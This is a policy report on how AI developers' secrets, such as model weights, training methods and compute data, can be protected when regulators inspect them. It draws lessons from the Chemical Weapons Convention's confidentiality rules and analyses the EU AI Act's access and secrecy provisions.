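# Protecting AI companies' secrets when governments and international bodies inspect them

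## What AI companies are asked to disclose and what a leak can cost

Confidentiality protection in AI regulation consists of the legal rules and technical methods that keep a developer's secrets from spreading after a government or international body has obtained them. A regulator may want to know whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, or whether a data centre is running a training job that its owner has not declared. To find out, the regulator has to see things that the developer shows to almost nobody else, and each disclosure puts a copy of the secret, or at least a person who knows it, outside the company.

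Some domestic laws already impose such duties. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give regulators technical documentation on request, as Margoni and King explain in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (2026). No treaty in force gives an international body comparable powers over AI, but researchers have worked out what such a treaty would require, and older treaties on chemical weapons show how company information would reach the international body.

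### From a treaty duty to a foreign government

Treaties bind states, which then regulate companies through national law. Suppose a group of states agreed to cap the computing power used to train any one model. Each state would first pass an implementing law, which turns the treaty duty into duties for companies and officials on its territory. That law would require a company with a large data centre to report its chips and keep records of what they are used for. The company would send the records to the national authority, the government body that collects company information under the implementing law and deals with the international body. The national authority would check the records, perhaps combine them with those of other companies, and send a declaration to the international body.

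The international body would then compare the declaration with other evidence. It might also send inspectors, who would learn things on site that the national authority had never handled. Finally, it would report to the other member states, because the purpose is to give them confidence. The Chemical Weapons Convention works roughly this way, and its Confidentiality Annex governs how inspectors and states handle what they learn. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes the arrangement for AI in terms borrowed from computer security. A government acts as the "Prover", which constrains the companies on its territory and must convince a "Verifier" that it complies.

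How much information moves along this path depends on the rule. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, worked through three policy goals:

- To locate AI chips, inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave.
- To rule out an oversized training run, a data centre could keep a register of its chips' activity. A verifier could re-run part of the declared work, for which it would need the code and data behind that work.
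- To test another country's model, evaluators would need proof that the weights they test are the ones the developer trained or deployed.

Baker and colleagues find that all such rules require the verifier to identify which models, data and code a developer used before it can run any test on them. Inspectors enforcing a safety treaty would therefore soon need access to a company's most valuable files, unless they can confirm facts about those files without reading them.

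### What the law protects

Trade secret law is the main legal protection for such files. The international standard is Article 39(2) of the WTO's Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS), which sets three conditions. The information must not be generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with that kind of information. It must have commercial value because it is secret. And the person lawfully in control of it must have taken reasonable steps, under the circumstances, to keep it secret. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) repeats these conditions almost word for word.

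A trade secret is more fragile than a patent. A patent holder publishes the invention and can still stop others from using it for a term of years, while the holder of a trade secret has no exclusive right. A rival may use the same method after discovering it independently, or after taking apart a lawfully acquired product, unless a contract forbids that. The first of the three conditions can also fail through no fault of the holder, because information that has become generally known in the field is no longer secret. The company can still seek damages from whoever leaked it, but under recital 27 of the directive, a court should not enforce a ban on using the information against someone who was not responsible for its becoming public. Recital 26 describes the possible effect on the holder as "devastating", because the holder cannot return to its position before the disclosure.

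Trade secret law protects companies even less against the state. Under Article 3(2) of the directive, acquiring or disclosing a trade secret is lawful to the extent that Union or national law requires or allows it. Article 1(2) leaves in place the rules under which authorities collect company information and release it to the public. Recital 18 preserves whatever confidentiality duties other laws place on authorities, so a company that hands over a secret depends on those laws. Article 39(3) of TRIPS protects data that companies submit to governments, but it does not help AI companies because it covers only test data for the approval of pharmaceutical and agricultural chemical products that use new chemical entities.

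Some of what an AI company keeps to itself would fail the legal test for a trade secret. Margoni and King argue that the huge collections of web text and images used to train large models rarely qualify, because they are too diffuse and anyone in the field could gather much of the same material. A developer's method for selecting data is a better candidate, as are private, specialised collections such as annotated medical images. Margoni and King also cite the legal scholar Tanya Aplin for the view that trade secrets law presupposes human-generated information. Taken literally, that would put the status of model weights in doubt, since a training run produces them, although the weights of an unreleased model seem to meet all three written conditions.

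Such doubts are one reason laws often protect a wider class of information. From here on, "confidential business information" means company information that an authority must not disclose, whether or not it meets the legal test for a trade secret. Margoni and King would prefer to read the phrase in the EU AI Act no more broadly than "trade secret", because a looser reading encourages companies to label any dataset or working method confidential. Their worry is reasonable for information that the public needs, but less so for a report on the layout of a data centre, which might fail the commercial test and still be dangerous in the wrong hands.

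### What each kind of information is worth to someone else

Model weights are the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Training details are the data, architecture, algorithms and settings used to make it. The two differ enormously in size. The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, at two bytes each, take up about two terabytes. Copying them over a connection of one gigabit per second would take more than four hours, which gives a watchful developer a chance to notice. A key training method may fit on one page, a few kilobytes of text, which a person can memorize and take out of the building.

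*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), written for the research institute RAND with the help of 20 experts in AI and security, examines this contrast between weights and methods. Developers can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but methods are scattered across code, documents, chat messages and the memories of staff. A custom training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, but the most valuable methods are not always the largest. Workshop participants said, for example, that the idea of the attention mechanism in the transformer, the design behind modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

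Stolen weights give the thief a working model without further research. A thief who steals a method still has to train a model with it, but the method can improve every model they train afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that pace, a rival who obtained a full year's worth of new methods could reach the same performance with roughly a third of the computing power. A thief without the chips, data and engineers to train models would have to sell the method to someone who has them.

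Compute data is information on the number, location, ownership and purpose of chips, data centres and computing work. Safety test results record a model's potentially dangerous capabilities and where its safeguards fail. In the table below, the entries for weights and algorithms follow Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, and the others are judgements about what a recipient could do with the information.

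| Information | Who would gain | Kind of harm | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Rival developers, hostile states and criminals with enough hardware to run the model | Commercial and military | No. Nobody can recall a copy, though it loses value as better models appear |
| Source code and algorithms | Companies and states that can train models of their own | Commercial and military | No. The advantage lasts until others find the same method or a better one |
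| Training data and settings | Rival developers; spies and blackmailers, if the data include users' conversations | Mainly commercial, with harm to privacy; military if the data concern weapons | No for private data and settings; little is lost where the data came from the open web |
| Safety test results | Attackers in search of weak safeguards; rivals and states that want to gauge an unreleased model | Commercial and military | Partly. The developer can repair a safeguard, but others still know what the model can do |
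| Compute data | States that plan espionage or sabotage; competitors and suppliers | Commercial and military | Partly. Chip counts go out of date, but a data centre stays where it is |

The rows overlap in practice. Whoever obtains a model's weights can also infer some of the methods behind it, so a rule that protects training details but leaves the weights poorly protected fails to protect either. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some methods give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. Any fixed term of secrecy will therefore be too long for some information and too short for the rest.

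### Publication, theft and misuse

An authority can lawfully make a company's secrets public when it has to answer a request under a public-records law or when it publishes the findings of an investigation. Because these disclosures are lawful, protection has to come from the wording of the law, above all from exemptions that let or require the authority to withhold the information.

A leak or theft already breaks the law, so stricter wording adds little and security matters more. Baker and colleagues count any unauthorised access as a leak, whether or not the information becomes public. That definition suits AI well, because a foreign intelligence service that copied a model's weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the developer might never learn of it.

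The authority may also use a secret against the company without making it public. A government that funds a national AI developer could pass along a competitor's training method to it. Officials who buy AI services could consult the company's compute data before they negotiate a price. Article 39(3) of TRIPS requires protection against "unfair commercial use" as well as against disclosure. Locks and encryption don't prevent such use when the authority holds the key. A legal limit on the purposes for which officials may use the information can help, as can an inspection method that never gives it to them. Baker and colleagues warn more broadly that verification without adequate restraint could concentrate information and power.

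Critics reply that companies conflate these dangers to keep regulators out. In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, a lawyer's commentary on the EU AI Act, Gauci argues that confidential disclosure to a regulator is not equivalent to publication. Gauci contends that reverse engineering and harm from competitors are mostly risks of publication, yet companies cite them, with little evidence, against regulators who are bound to secrecy. The distinction is sound, and it is reason enough to reject many blanket refusals. It is not enough to resolve the dispute over weights and the most valuable methods, because a capable thief could still steal them from a regulator bound to secrecy.

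### How well developers guard their weights

RAND also published the scale usually used to rate protection against theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sets out five security levels for weights, each matched to a stronger class of attacker. Their analysis covered 38 routes of attack, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology's page on the effort to reach the highest level. Level 3 is meant to stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extended the scale to training methods, say Level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading cyber powers, meaning those that such a power can carry out more than 100 times a year. They say Level 5 should plausibly stop most of the handful of operations that the most capable states prioritize most.

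Leading developers have not reached level 4. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, December 5, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. Unnamed sources alone are weak support, but other evidence is consistent with their account. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies' practices, told the Financial Times on the record that neither is fully at level 3. Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its security was insufficient against sophisticated insiders and government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. A newsletter article, *Closing the AI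 Security Gap* (2026), places frontier companies at roughly level 3.

AI companies have begun to hire people from US intelligence agencies to counter foreign spies, as Constantin reports in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026). According to Rosen, stronger protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting employees' access, all of which could slow the development of new models.

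An authority that stores a copy of the weights becomes one more target, and an attacker needs to breach only the weakest holder. To use invented but modest figures, if five holders each have an independent 2 per cent chance of losing the file in a given year, the chance that at least one loses it is almost 10 per cent. If an authority's defences are worse than the developer's, the developer's own spending on security buys correspondingly less protection.

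The difficulty in protecting training methods lies more with people than with servers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues base their defence on compartments, so that as few people as possible know a whole method. They call for strict international travel policies at level 4, and at level 5 nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. Either rule would make the job hard for an international inspector who visits several developers in several countries.

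## How the Chemical Weapons Convention protects company information

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Many chemicals used to make them also have commercial uses, so the treaty allows inspections of civilian plants as well as military sites. The inspectors belong to the Technical Secretariat, the permanent staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. A Director-General leads the Secretariat.

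An inspector visiting a plant may see a process that competitors have spent years trying to work out. The treaty addresses this risk in its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* (the Confidentiality Annex), published by the OPCW. The Annex has the same legal force as the treaty's articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. The OPCW (2017) sets out the detailed rules in its *Policy on Confidentiality*, which member states first adopted in 1997.

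### What inspectors may ask for

Under the Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW may require only the minimum information it needs to do its work on time, and it must specify that information as precisely as possible. Inspectors may request only what their mandate calls for. If they come across unrelated information, they must not record it.

The annual declarations that states send to The Hague reveal quantities and activities but few technical secrets. According to *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2016), the UK National Authority's guide for industry, inspectors know little or nothing about a plant's manufacturing processes before they arrive, because companies do not have to declare them. Inspectors can get the most valuable information only at the plant.

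There the host can rely on managed access, an inspection in which it may shield sensitive items as long as it still shows that it complies. The full procedure is in Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. Part X covers challenge inspections, which any member state can request at any site in another member state, declared or not, when it suspects a violation. The host may:

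- clear sensitive papers out of offices;
- cover equipment and displays, and log off computers;
- limit the analysis of samples to whether listed chemicals, or the products of their breakdown, are present;
- ask the inspectors to choose a certain number or percentage of buildings to enter, instead of entering all of them;
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site.

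In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show that anything it has shielded is unrelated to the suspected violation. It might lift part of a cover, or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors choose which buildings to enter, so the host cannot know in advance which ones it will have to open. Suppose a site has 20 storage bunkers and the inspectors may open five at random. If only one bunker holds illegal stock, they have a 25 per cent chance of finding it. If four do, the chance of finding at least one rises to about 72 per cent. Random selection therefore protects most of the host's secrets and gives inspectors a good chance of detecting a large violation, but a much poorer chance of detecting a small one.

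The host country cannot refuse a challenge inspection outright. It must give inspectors access within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, and as much access as its constitutional rules on property and searches allow. It may take measures to protect national security, but not to conceal a breach of the treaty.

The UK National Authority notes that no state has yet requested a challenge inspection, although Britain and others have held practice ones with the OPCW. Exercises can show that covers and random selection are workable, but they reveal less about how a government under real suspicion would negotiate over a locked building. In the routine inspections that companies do receive, a state may likewise take whatever measures it considers necessary to protect confidentiality, provided that it still demonstrates compliance.

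### Three levels of secrecy

Information is confidential if the state that supplied it says so, or if the Director-General judges that unauthorised disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage that state or the working of the treaty. Each confidential item receives one of three classification levels. Under the OPCW policy, the level depends on how much damage disclosure could do and how much selective advantage it could give to a person, company or state. The second factor covers information that leaks to a single competitor without becoming public.

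| Level | What unauthorised disclosure would do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Harm the effectiveness or credibility of the treaty, or the interests of a state, company or individual | General reports on verification, routine confidential letters, internal working papers |
| Protected | Possibly cause substantial damage to any of these | Unpublished information on production processes, general cost data, inspection reports, agreements on how to inspect a particular plant |
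| Highly Protected | Cause serious damage to the treaty, to national security or to commercial secrecy | Samples and their analysis, process flow diagrams, site photographs and plans, lists of customers and the amounts they bought |

The state that supplies information chooses its confidentiality level, and may use any of the three levels for its declarations. If the state doesn't choose one, the Director-General applies a provisional level and asks the state which it wants. Sensitive information that an inspector sees before it has been classified is treated as Highly Protected until the inspected state chooses a different level. A report that draws on several documents is normally classified at least as high as the highest-classified of them, because facts can reveal more in combination than separately.

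The classification level can be lowered only with the written consent of the state that supplied the information, and the classification lasts indefinitely unless that state has set an end date. Even declassified information needs separate approval before it can be made public. In a supplement to its handbook on declarations, the OPCW (2008) added that it does not make any information from a member state public without that state's consent, even if the state never classified it.

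These rules strongly favour secrecy. A state gains little by agreeing to declassify an old file, so many files will probably stay closed long after they have lost their commercial value. Before the treaty was complete, Greco (1991) warned in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* that too strict a regime could hamper the openness on which confidence in a treaty depends. Greco cited the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. There had been few allegations of misconduct by its staff, and none very significant, but the agency faced growing calls to tell the public more.

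The power to classify belongs to the state, not the company, so a company that wants its process diagram marked Highly Protected has to persuade its own government. Greco noted that the draft Annex did not mention proposals from the companies whose plants would be open to inspection, and suggested that states should take such proposals into account. The final Annex does not mention them either.

### Who may read the files

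OPCW staff of any rank can see confidential files only if their job requires it, as set out in a formal description of the post. Access to Highly Protected material also requires written authorisation in each case. The Secretariat records who has had access to each item and when. Copying a Highly Protected document requires the consent of an authorised senior colleague, and every copy is numbered. Files identify plants by code as far as effective verification allows.

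The Annex allows photographs, plans and other documents that inspectors need only for one plant to be kept there under lock and key. Under OPCW policy, inspectors are expected in most inspections to read the most sensitive material, such as process diagrams and customer lists, on site and hand it back.

Inspectors can also carry secrets out by accident. The policy defines information broadly enough to include chemical traces in dust and anything a person perceives. An inspector may therefore have to change clothes, leave personal belongings outside or clean the equipment before departure. If cleaning is not enough, the host can keep the affected parts or, as a last resort, the whole instrument. The host also receives a list and copies of the material the team has gathered. Anything missing from that list counts as irrelevant, and the team must return it or destroy it under the host's supervision.

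Similar limits apply to the inspection report, which may contain only facts relevant to compliance. The inspected state can argue that a fact is irrelevant, but if the inspection team still disagrees after full consultation, the state cannot keep it out of the preliminary findings. Where necessary, the Secretariat rewrites the information in a less sensitive form before anyone outside the Secretariat and the inspected state receives it.

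Every employee signs an individual secrecy agreement that covers their period of employment and the five years after it. The Confidentiality Annex also forbids staff to disclose confidential information after they leave, with no end date. It gives states at least 30 days' notice before an employee receives clearance for confidential information about activities on their territory. For inspectors, the notice of their proposed appointment meets this requirement. Part II of the Verification Annex entitles states to learn each proposed inspector's name, nationality and qualifications, and to say whether they accept that person.

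### What every member state receives

Even a declaration marked Highly Protected is available to more than 190 governments, because the Annex requires the Secretariat to routinely give member states the data they need to be assured that the others comply. This data includes the initial and annual declarations, and the OPCW policy treats every member as having an "unquestionable need to know" it. Each government must guard a declaration according to its classification level and, on request, explain how it does so.

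The Chemical Weapons Convention determines who receives a document, and recipients must guard it according to its classification level. Sharing documents this way lets states check one another, but the information is only as safe as the least careful recipient keeps it. A company whose annual output is commercially sensitive has to rely on officials in countries it has never dealt with. The treaty reduces this risk mainly by leaving technical secrets out of declarations.

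Under the convention's confidentiality policy, a confidential label must not conceal non-compliance or weaken a state's duty to demonstrate compliance. Disputes can still arise, because a government that covers a machine during an inspection will say it is unrelated to chemical weapons. The inspectors can then ask for other evidence and record that their access was incomplete.

### One plant, from declaration to archive

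A hypothetical company in northern England uses 40 tonnes a year of a Schedule 2 chemical to make a flame retardant. The treaty groups chemicals into three schedules, roughly by their danger as weapons and their commercial use, and those in Schedule 2 have limited commercial use. The company's secrets are the catalyst on its flame-retardant line and a small pilot line where it develops a medicine for a customer.

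Early each year, the company reports the 40 tonnes through a secure online database. The national authority then forwards the figure to The Hague through the OPCW's Secure Information Exchange, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). In 2008 the OPCW still asked states to deliver confidential papers by hand to a particular room at its headquarters, in the presence of two staff members. Only nine British organisations declared past activities with Schedule 2 chemicals in 2025, so replacing the plant's name with a code would not conceal much from someone who knows the industry.

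Inspectors visit each British Schedule 2 site every three or four years on average, usually in teams of two to four. The national authority telephones the company at least 48 hours before the team arrives. At the airport, officials check the inspectors' equipment against an approved list. Two civil servants and a technical adviser from the defence laboratory at Porton Down then escort the team to the plant.

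The visit starts with a briefing of at most three hours, in which the manager identifies the pilot line as sensitive and unrelated. India's national authority, NACWC, also includes access restrictions and confidentiality rules in this briefing. Staff cover the pilot line's control panel, and the inspectors look in from the door to confirm that the vessels are too small to matter. The inspectors then check the 40 tonnes against the production records and study a flow diagram of the flame-retardant line in a room that they lock and seal whenever they leave.

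The inspection may take up to 96 hours, with another 24 for the report. In this case the inspectors report that the declared quantities match the records and that they found no sign of undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, the most dangerous group. The report mentions neither the catalyst nor the medicine. The flow diagram goes back into the company's safe. The British government marks the report Protected, and the Secretariat stores it under a code. It stays Protected unless the government set an end date or later agrees in writing to a change. Other member states can obtain the company's declaration and learn that it used 40 tonnes. The archive contains no record of the catalyst, but the inspectors who studied the diagram know what it is.

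### How American and British law protect the company

The Annex sets duties for the OPCW and for states, so national implementing laws have to specify when an individual official may give a company's information to a journalist or another department.

In the United States, section 404 of the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 bars the government from releasing confidential business information from declarations or inspections in response to Freedom of Information Act requests. BIS's *Confidential Business Information*, a regulation of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, lists broad categories of protected information, including pricing and research data, any chemical structure, any plant design or operating method, and other trade secrets. It also shows which boxes on the declaration forms contain such information, so a company need not justify secrecy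 for each entry. For an attachment, the company normally has to identify the sensitive parts and explain how disclosure would harm its competitive position.

The Act makes four main exceptions. The government must pass information to the OPCW and other member states as the treaty requires. It must give information to a congressional committee with jurisdiction if the chair or ranking minority member asks in writing. It must also share information with federal agencies that need it to enforce this or any other law. And it must disclose information when it determines that disclosure is in the national interest. Under an executive order published on govinfo, the US National Authority makes that decision together with other agencies, and it may not permit a disclosure that would conflict with national security or law enforcement.

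A company normally receives 30 days' notice of a national-interest disclosure and can object at a hearing, but the government can skip the notice for national security or law enforcement reasons. The notice rule does not apply to the other three exceptions, so a company might not learn that a committee or another agency has obtained its data. The enforcement exception is especially broad because information that a company supplied for a weapons treaty could support a case against it under an unrelated law.

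A current or former official who knowingly and wilfully discloses protected information faces up to five years in prison, a fine or both. The Act extends its provisions to employees of the Technical Secretariat. When the United States sends information to The Hague, its policy is to mark all facility data in declarations Protected, and to mark business secrets that inspectors learn on site either Protected or Highly Protected.

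British law takes a simpler approach. Section 32 of the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996*, as originally enacted, bans the disclosure of any information about a particular business that was obtained under the Act or the treaty. The company does not have to show that the information is secret or valuable. The ban applies to everyone, not only officials, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison. The eight exceptions include the company's consent, the purposes of the treaty, criminal investigations, public emergencies and national security. The section does not require the government to warn the company before a disclosure.

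The British Act has an exception that allows disclosure for the purposes of the Act, but the exception does not cover the government's annual report to Parliament. The report for 2025 therefore gives the number of organisations that made declarations but does not name any company.

The British ban lasts only as long as someone carries on the relevant business or activity. If our flame-retardant maker closed and sold its catalyst recipe, the recipe might still be valuable after its statutory protection ended. The American provision has no such time limit, but the British ban covers more people and does not depend on a list of confidential categories. An AI law could combine the wider British coverage with the American notice and hearing.

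### Why negotiators wrote the rules this way

The Annex grew out of chemical companies' fears for their business secrets and governments' fears for their military secrets. Greco describes a widely shared belief in 1991 that the treaty could pose the greatest risk of losing confidential information in the history of arms control.

After chemical weapons were used in the Iran–Iraq war and US–Soviet relations improved, the main Western chemical industry associations supported the treaty in principle but insisted that it protect business information. Their representatives met the negotiators regularly in Geneva, and in June 1991 they submitted joint proposals on verification.

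The final rules reflect some of the chemical companies' preferences but not others. Companies strongly favoured an agreement for each plant that would settle in advance where inspectors could go and which records they could see. Sweden proposed dropping these agreements because of their cost, and pointed out that the Secretariat would then not need to store detailed information about each plant. The final rules kept the agreements, and the Annex requires them to cover access, sampling and the storage of papers on site. The European chemical industry's federation also wanted to limit an additional type of inspection to Schedule 1 chemicals, partly to avoid the loss of secrets, but most Western governments thought this would be ineffective. Inspectors today visit plants that handle chemicals from all three schedules, as well as other plants.

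France proposed a separate confidentiality annex in 1989 to gather the scattered provisions in one place. An early draft of the classification system had four categories, based on whether information could go to the public, to member states, only to the Secretariat, or nowhere beyond the inspected plant. The final system classifies information by the damage that disclosure would do. This avoided a problem with the draft, under which a label that barred a document from leaving the Secretariat would also have kept it from the states that needed it to check compliance.

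Managed access grew out of trial inspections that governments held at their own sites before the treaty was complete. Britain held four at military facilities, where inspectors chose at random which areas to enter. It concluded that inspectors could do their job without learning secrets, even where nuclear weapons were stored. The United States used two trials to test a method from the former East Germany, in which inspectors begin with the least intrusive steps and go further only if the results require it. Part X of the Verification Annex includes both random selection and this step-by-step method.

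Some non-aligned states were reluctant to accept mandatory inspections on request, and the US administration was leaning towards a limited right of refusal. The trials gave governments less reason to demand a veto, because they showed that inspectors could walk through a weapons store without learning its secrets. But these were rehearsals by governments that wanted to find a workable procedure. They are good evidence that a cooperative host can protect its secrets, and much weaker evidence that inspectors could catch an uncooperative one. Several trial reports described a climate of cooperation as fundamental to solving confidentiality problems quickly.

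### What would work for AI

The OPCW's office rules would transfer to an AI inspectorate with little change because they do not depend on chemistry. They include written limits on access, a log of every reader, the highest level of protection for unclassified material, and a state's right to examine the list of proposed inspectors. Replacing company names with codes would be less effective for AI, because only a few developers train the largest models and a file that mentions the size of a training run could identify the company.

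Declarations would need more caution. If an AI treaty copied the rule that all members receive them, the information in them would be only as safe as the least secure government that holds it. Sharing a country's total number of chips this way might be acceptable, but the floor plan of a data centre or a description of its defences would help a state planning sabotage. The chemical treaty suggests a sensible division, in which declarations contain the figures that other states need and the detailed plans stay at the site.

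On-site storage would suit model weights particularly well. Inspectors could test a model on the developer's own machines and leave with the results, just as chemical inspectors read a flow diagram and return it. The inspectorate would then have no copy of the weights that could be stolen from it. Inspectors can't memorize terabytes of weights, and a search at the exit has a fair chance of finding a storage device.

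Managed access would work for AI inspections only where the inspector can check compliance without seeing the secret. This is often possible in a chemical plant, where inspectors can test for a banned substance without learning what the catalyst is, and can measure a tank while the control panel is covered. Counting chips is similar. Suppose an undeclared training run occupies 100 of a data centre's 1,000 racks of chips. If inspectors choose 50 racks at random, they have a better than 99 per cent chance of including at least one used in the run. They would still need a way to recognise the run, and they would have to arrive before the operator could stop or move it. The 108 hours that the chemical treaty allows would be far too long, since an operator can halt a computing job in minutes and the job, unlike chemical production, leaves no residue in the soil.

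Inspecting the training itself is harder, because the code that a verifier has to re-run may contain the valuable method. The developer cannot hide that code the way a host can cover unrelated equipment, because the inspector needs to check it. Part X also lets a host log off its computers, which is reasonable when they are unrelated to the inspection but would defeat an inspection of what the computers are doing.

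Inspectors' memories are a greater problem for AI companies than for chemical companies. A rival who hears about a catalyst may still need months to reproduce the process, while a competent engineer who hears about a new training method can sometimes test it within days. The OPCW's broad definition of information already covers what inspectors see or hear, but its practical remedies only work for objects they can leave behind, such as notebooks, contaminated boots and process diagrams.

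The five-year secrecy agreement is probably long enough for most such ideas. If algorithms kept improving at their estimated pace from 2012 to 2023, the same result would take less than a hundredth of the computing power after five years, and most of today's methods would be out of date. The danger is greatest in the first year, when a former inspector might join a competitor. The Annex forbids inspectors from disclosing secrets but not from taking such a job, and a developer would struggle to prove that its rival learned a method from the new employee rather than discovering it independently.

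An AI treaty could require inspectors to wait before working for a developer, though this would make it harder to recruit the few people with the necessary skills. It could also split the work so that no inspector sees a developer's complete method. The best protection is for inspectors never to see the method. The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a modest precedent in its restricted sample analysis, which shows inspectors only whether a sample contains a listed chemical.

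## Secrecy duties and inspection powers under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act gives the regulator wide powers of access and imposes a duty of secrecy on everyone who uses them. It takes this approach because a regulator may have to examine an AI model itself to learn how dangerous it is, whereas chemical inspectors can often confirm that a plant complies without learning its most valuable secrets. The powers cover general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task and which other companies build into their own products. The Act calls a company that develops such a model and puts it on the market a "provider".

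### What the Commission can demand

The European Commission has exclusive power to enforce the rules for providers of general-purpose models, and it acts through its AI Office. The enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The amended text of the Act, which a law firm has marked up in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains three main powers:

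- Under Article 91, the Commission may request the technical documentation that providers must keep, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fines.
- Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate the model. The Commission may request access through an application programming interface (API), the channel through which outside software sends questions to a model, or by other technical means, including source code.
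- Under Article 93, the Commission may require a provider to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance only if the information it obtained under Article 91 was insufficient. This condition resembles the step-by-step method of chemical inspections. When the AI Office investigates systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause, it can evaluate the model without requesting information first, after consulting a board of member states' representatives.

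Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, withholds or misstates information, or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage limit applies to providers with a turnover above €500 million, so one with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A provider might value a training method at more than that, but paying the fine would not stop the Commission from restricting the model.

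In July 2026, a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus added on-site inspections for AI systems (the finished products built on models) that the AI Office supervises directly. If national law requires a judge's permission to enter the premises, the judge may ask why the AI Office suspects a breach but may not demand information from its case file. The AI Office may use what it collects in these inspections only for the purposes of the Act. Articles 91 and 92 contain no such provision for information about models.

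National regulators can also obtain information about a model from the AI Office. If a regulator cannot finish investigating a high-risk AI system without that information, the Office must, within 30 days, supply whatever it considers relevant. A secret that a provider gave to the AI Office can therefore reach an authority in any of the 27 member states.

### The secrecy duty in Article 78

Under Article 78, the Commission, national regulators, the bodies that certify products and anyone else involved in applying the Act must protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code (Future of Life Institute, *Article 78*). The article does not mention model weights, but the weights of an unreleased model fit easily within confidential business information. It makes an exception for the cases in Article 5 of the trade secrets directive, which include journalism and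 exposing wrongdoing in the public interest.

Article 78(2) allows authorities to request only data that is "strictly necessary" to assess risk and exercise their powers, and requires them to protect the data they collect. The Act does not define "strictly necessary", so the Commission is the first to interpret it, and a provider that disagrees has to persuade a court.

Authorities must also take "adequate and effective" cybersecurity measures. Article 78 does not tie this duty to a technical standard such as RAND's security levels. A provider that has spent heavily to reach Level 3 cannot tell from the law whether the Commission's systems would stop the same attackers.

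Finally, authorities must delete data as soon as they no longer need it for the purpose they obtained it for. The Commission could argue that it needs the evidence for as long as it can impose a fine, which is five years from the infringement. Each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years plus any time spent in court. A copy of a model's weights would lose most of its commercial value well before that limit, but an attacker would have had years to find it.

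Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union adds a personal duty of professional secrecy for EU officials, other staff and members of committees. They may not disclose information about companies, their business relations or their costs, whether they remember it or held it in documents. The duty lasts indefinitely after they leave their posts, like the lasting duty on former OPCW staff.

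The Digital Omnibus amended many parts of the Act but did not change the wording of Article 78. That article allows information to be exchanged with non-EU regulators that guarantee adequate confidentiality. Other rules govern public requests for EU documents and claims for damages after a leak.

### Access to weights, code and servers

Article 92 mentions source code but not model weights. The European Commission set out the details in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers took effect.

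Under Article 2 of this implementing regulation, the Commission may request access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, as well as the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs. It may request every level of access that the provider gives its own employees, and the words "but is not limited to" mean that it may request more. Providers had some warning, because the Commission put a draft out to consultation, according to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*, and MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that the draft already covered source code, weights and hosting infrastructure.

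Wide access helps evaluators because having the weights lets them remove the provider's filters and find out what the model is capable of, whereas an API shows only the answers those filters let through. The regulation also forbids technical constraints that would materially impede an appropriate evaluation. A provider could not comply by offering a connection that makes testing impractically slow, and the Commission may set minimum speeds in advance.

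Each decision to request access must specify the technical means, model components, conditions and deadline. The implementing regulation requires access to be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", which is looser than the Act's "strictly necessary" limit. The regulation cannot override the Act, so the stricter limit still applies to requests for data. It is less clear whether an official who examines weights on the provider's own servers is requesting data.

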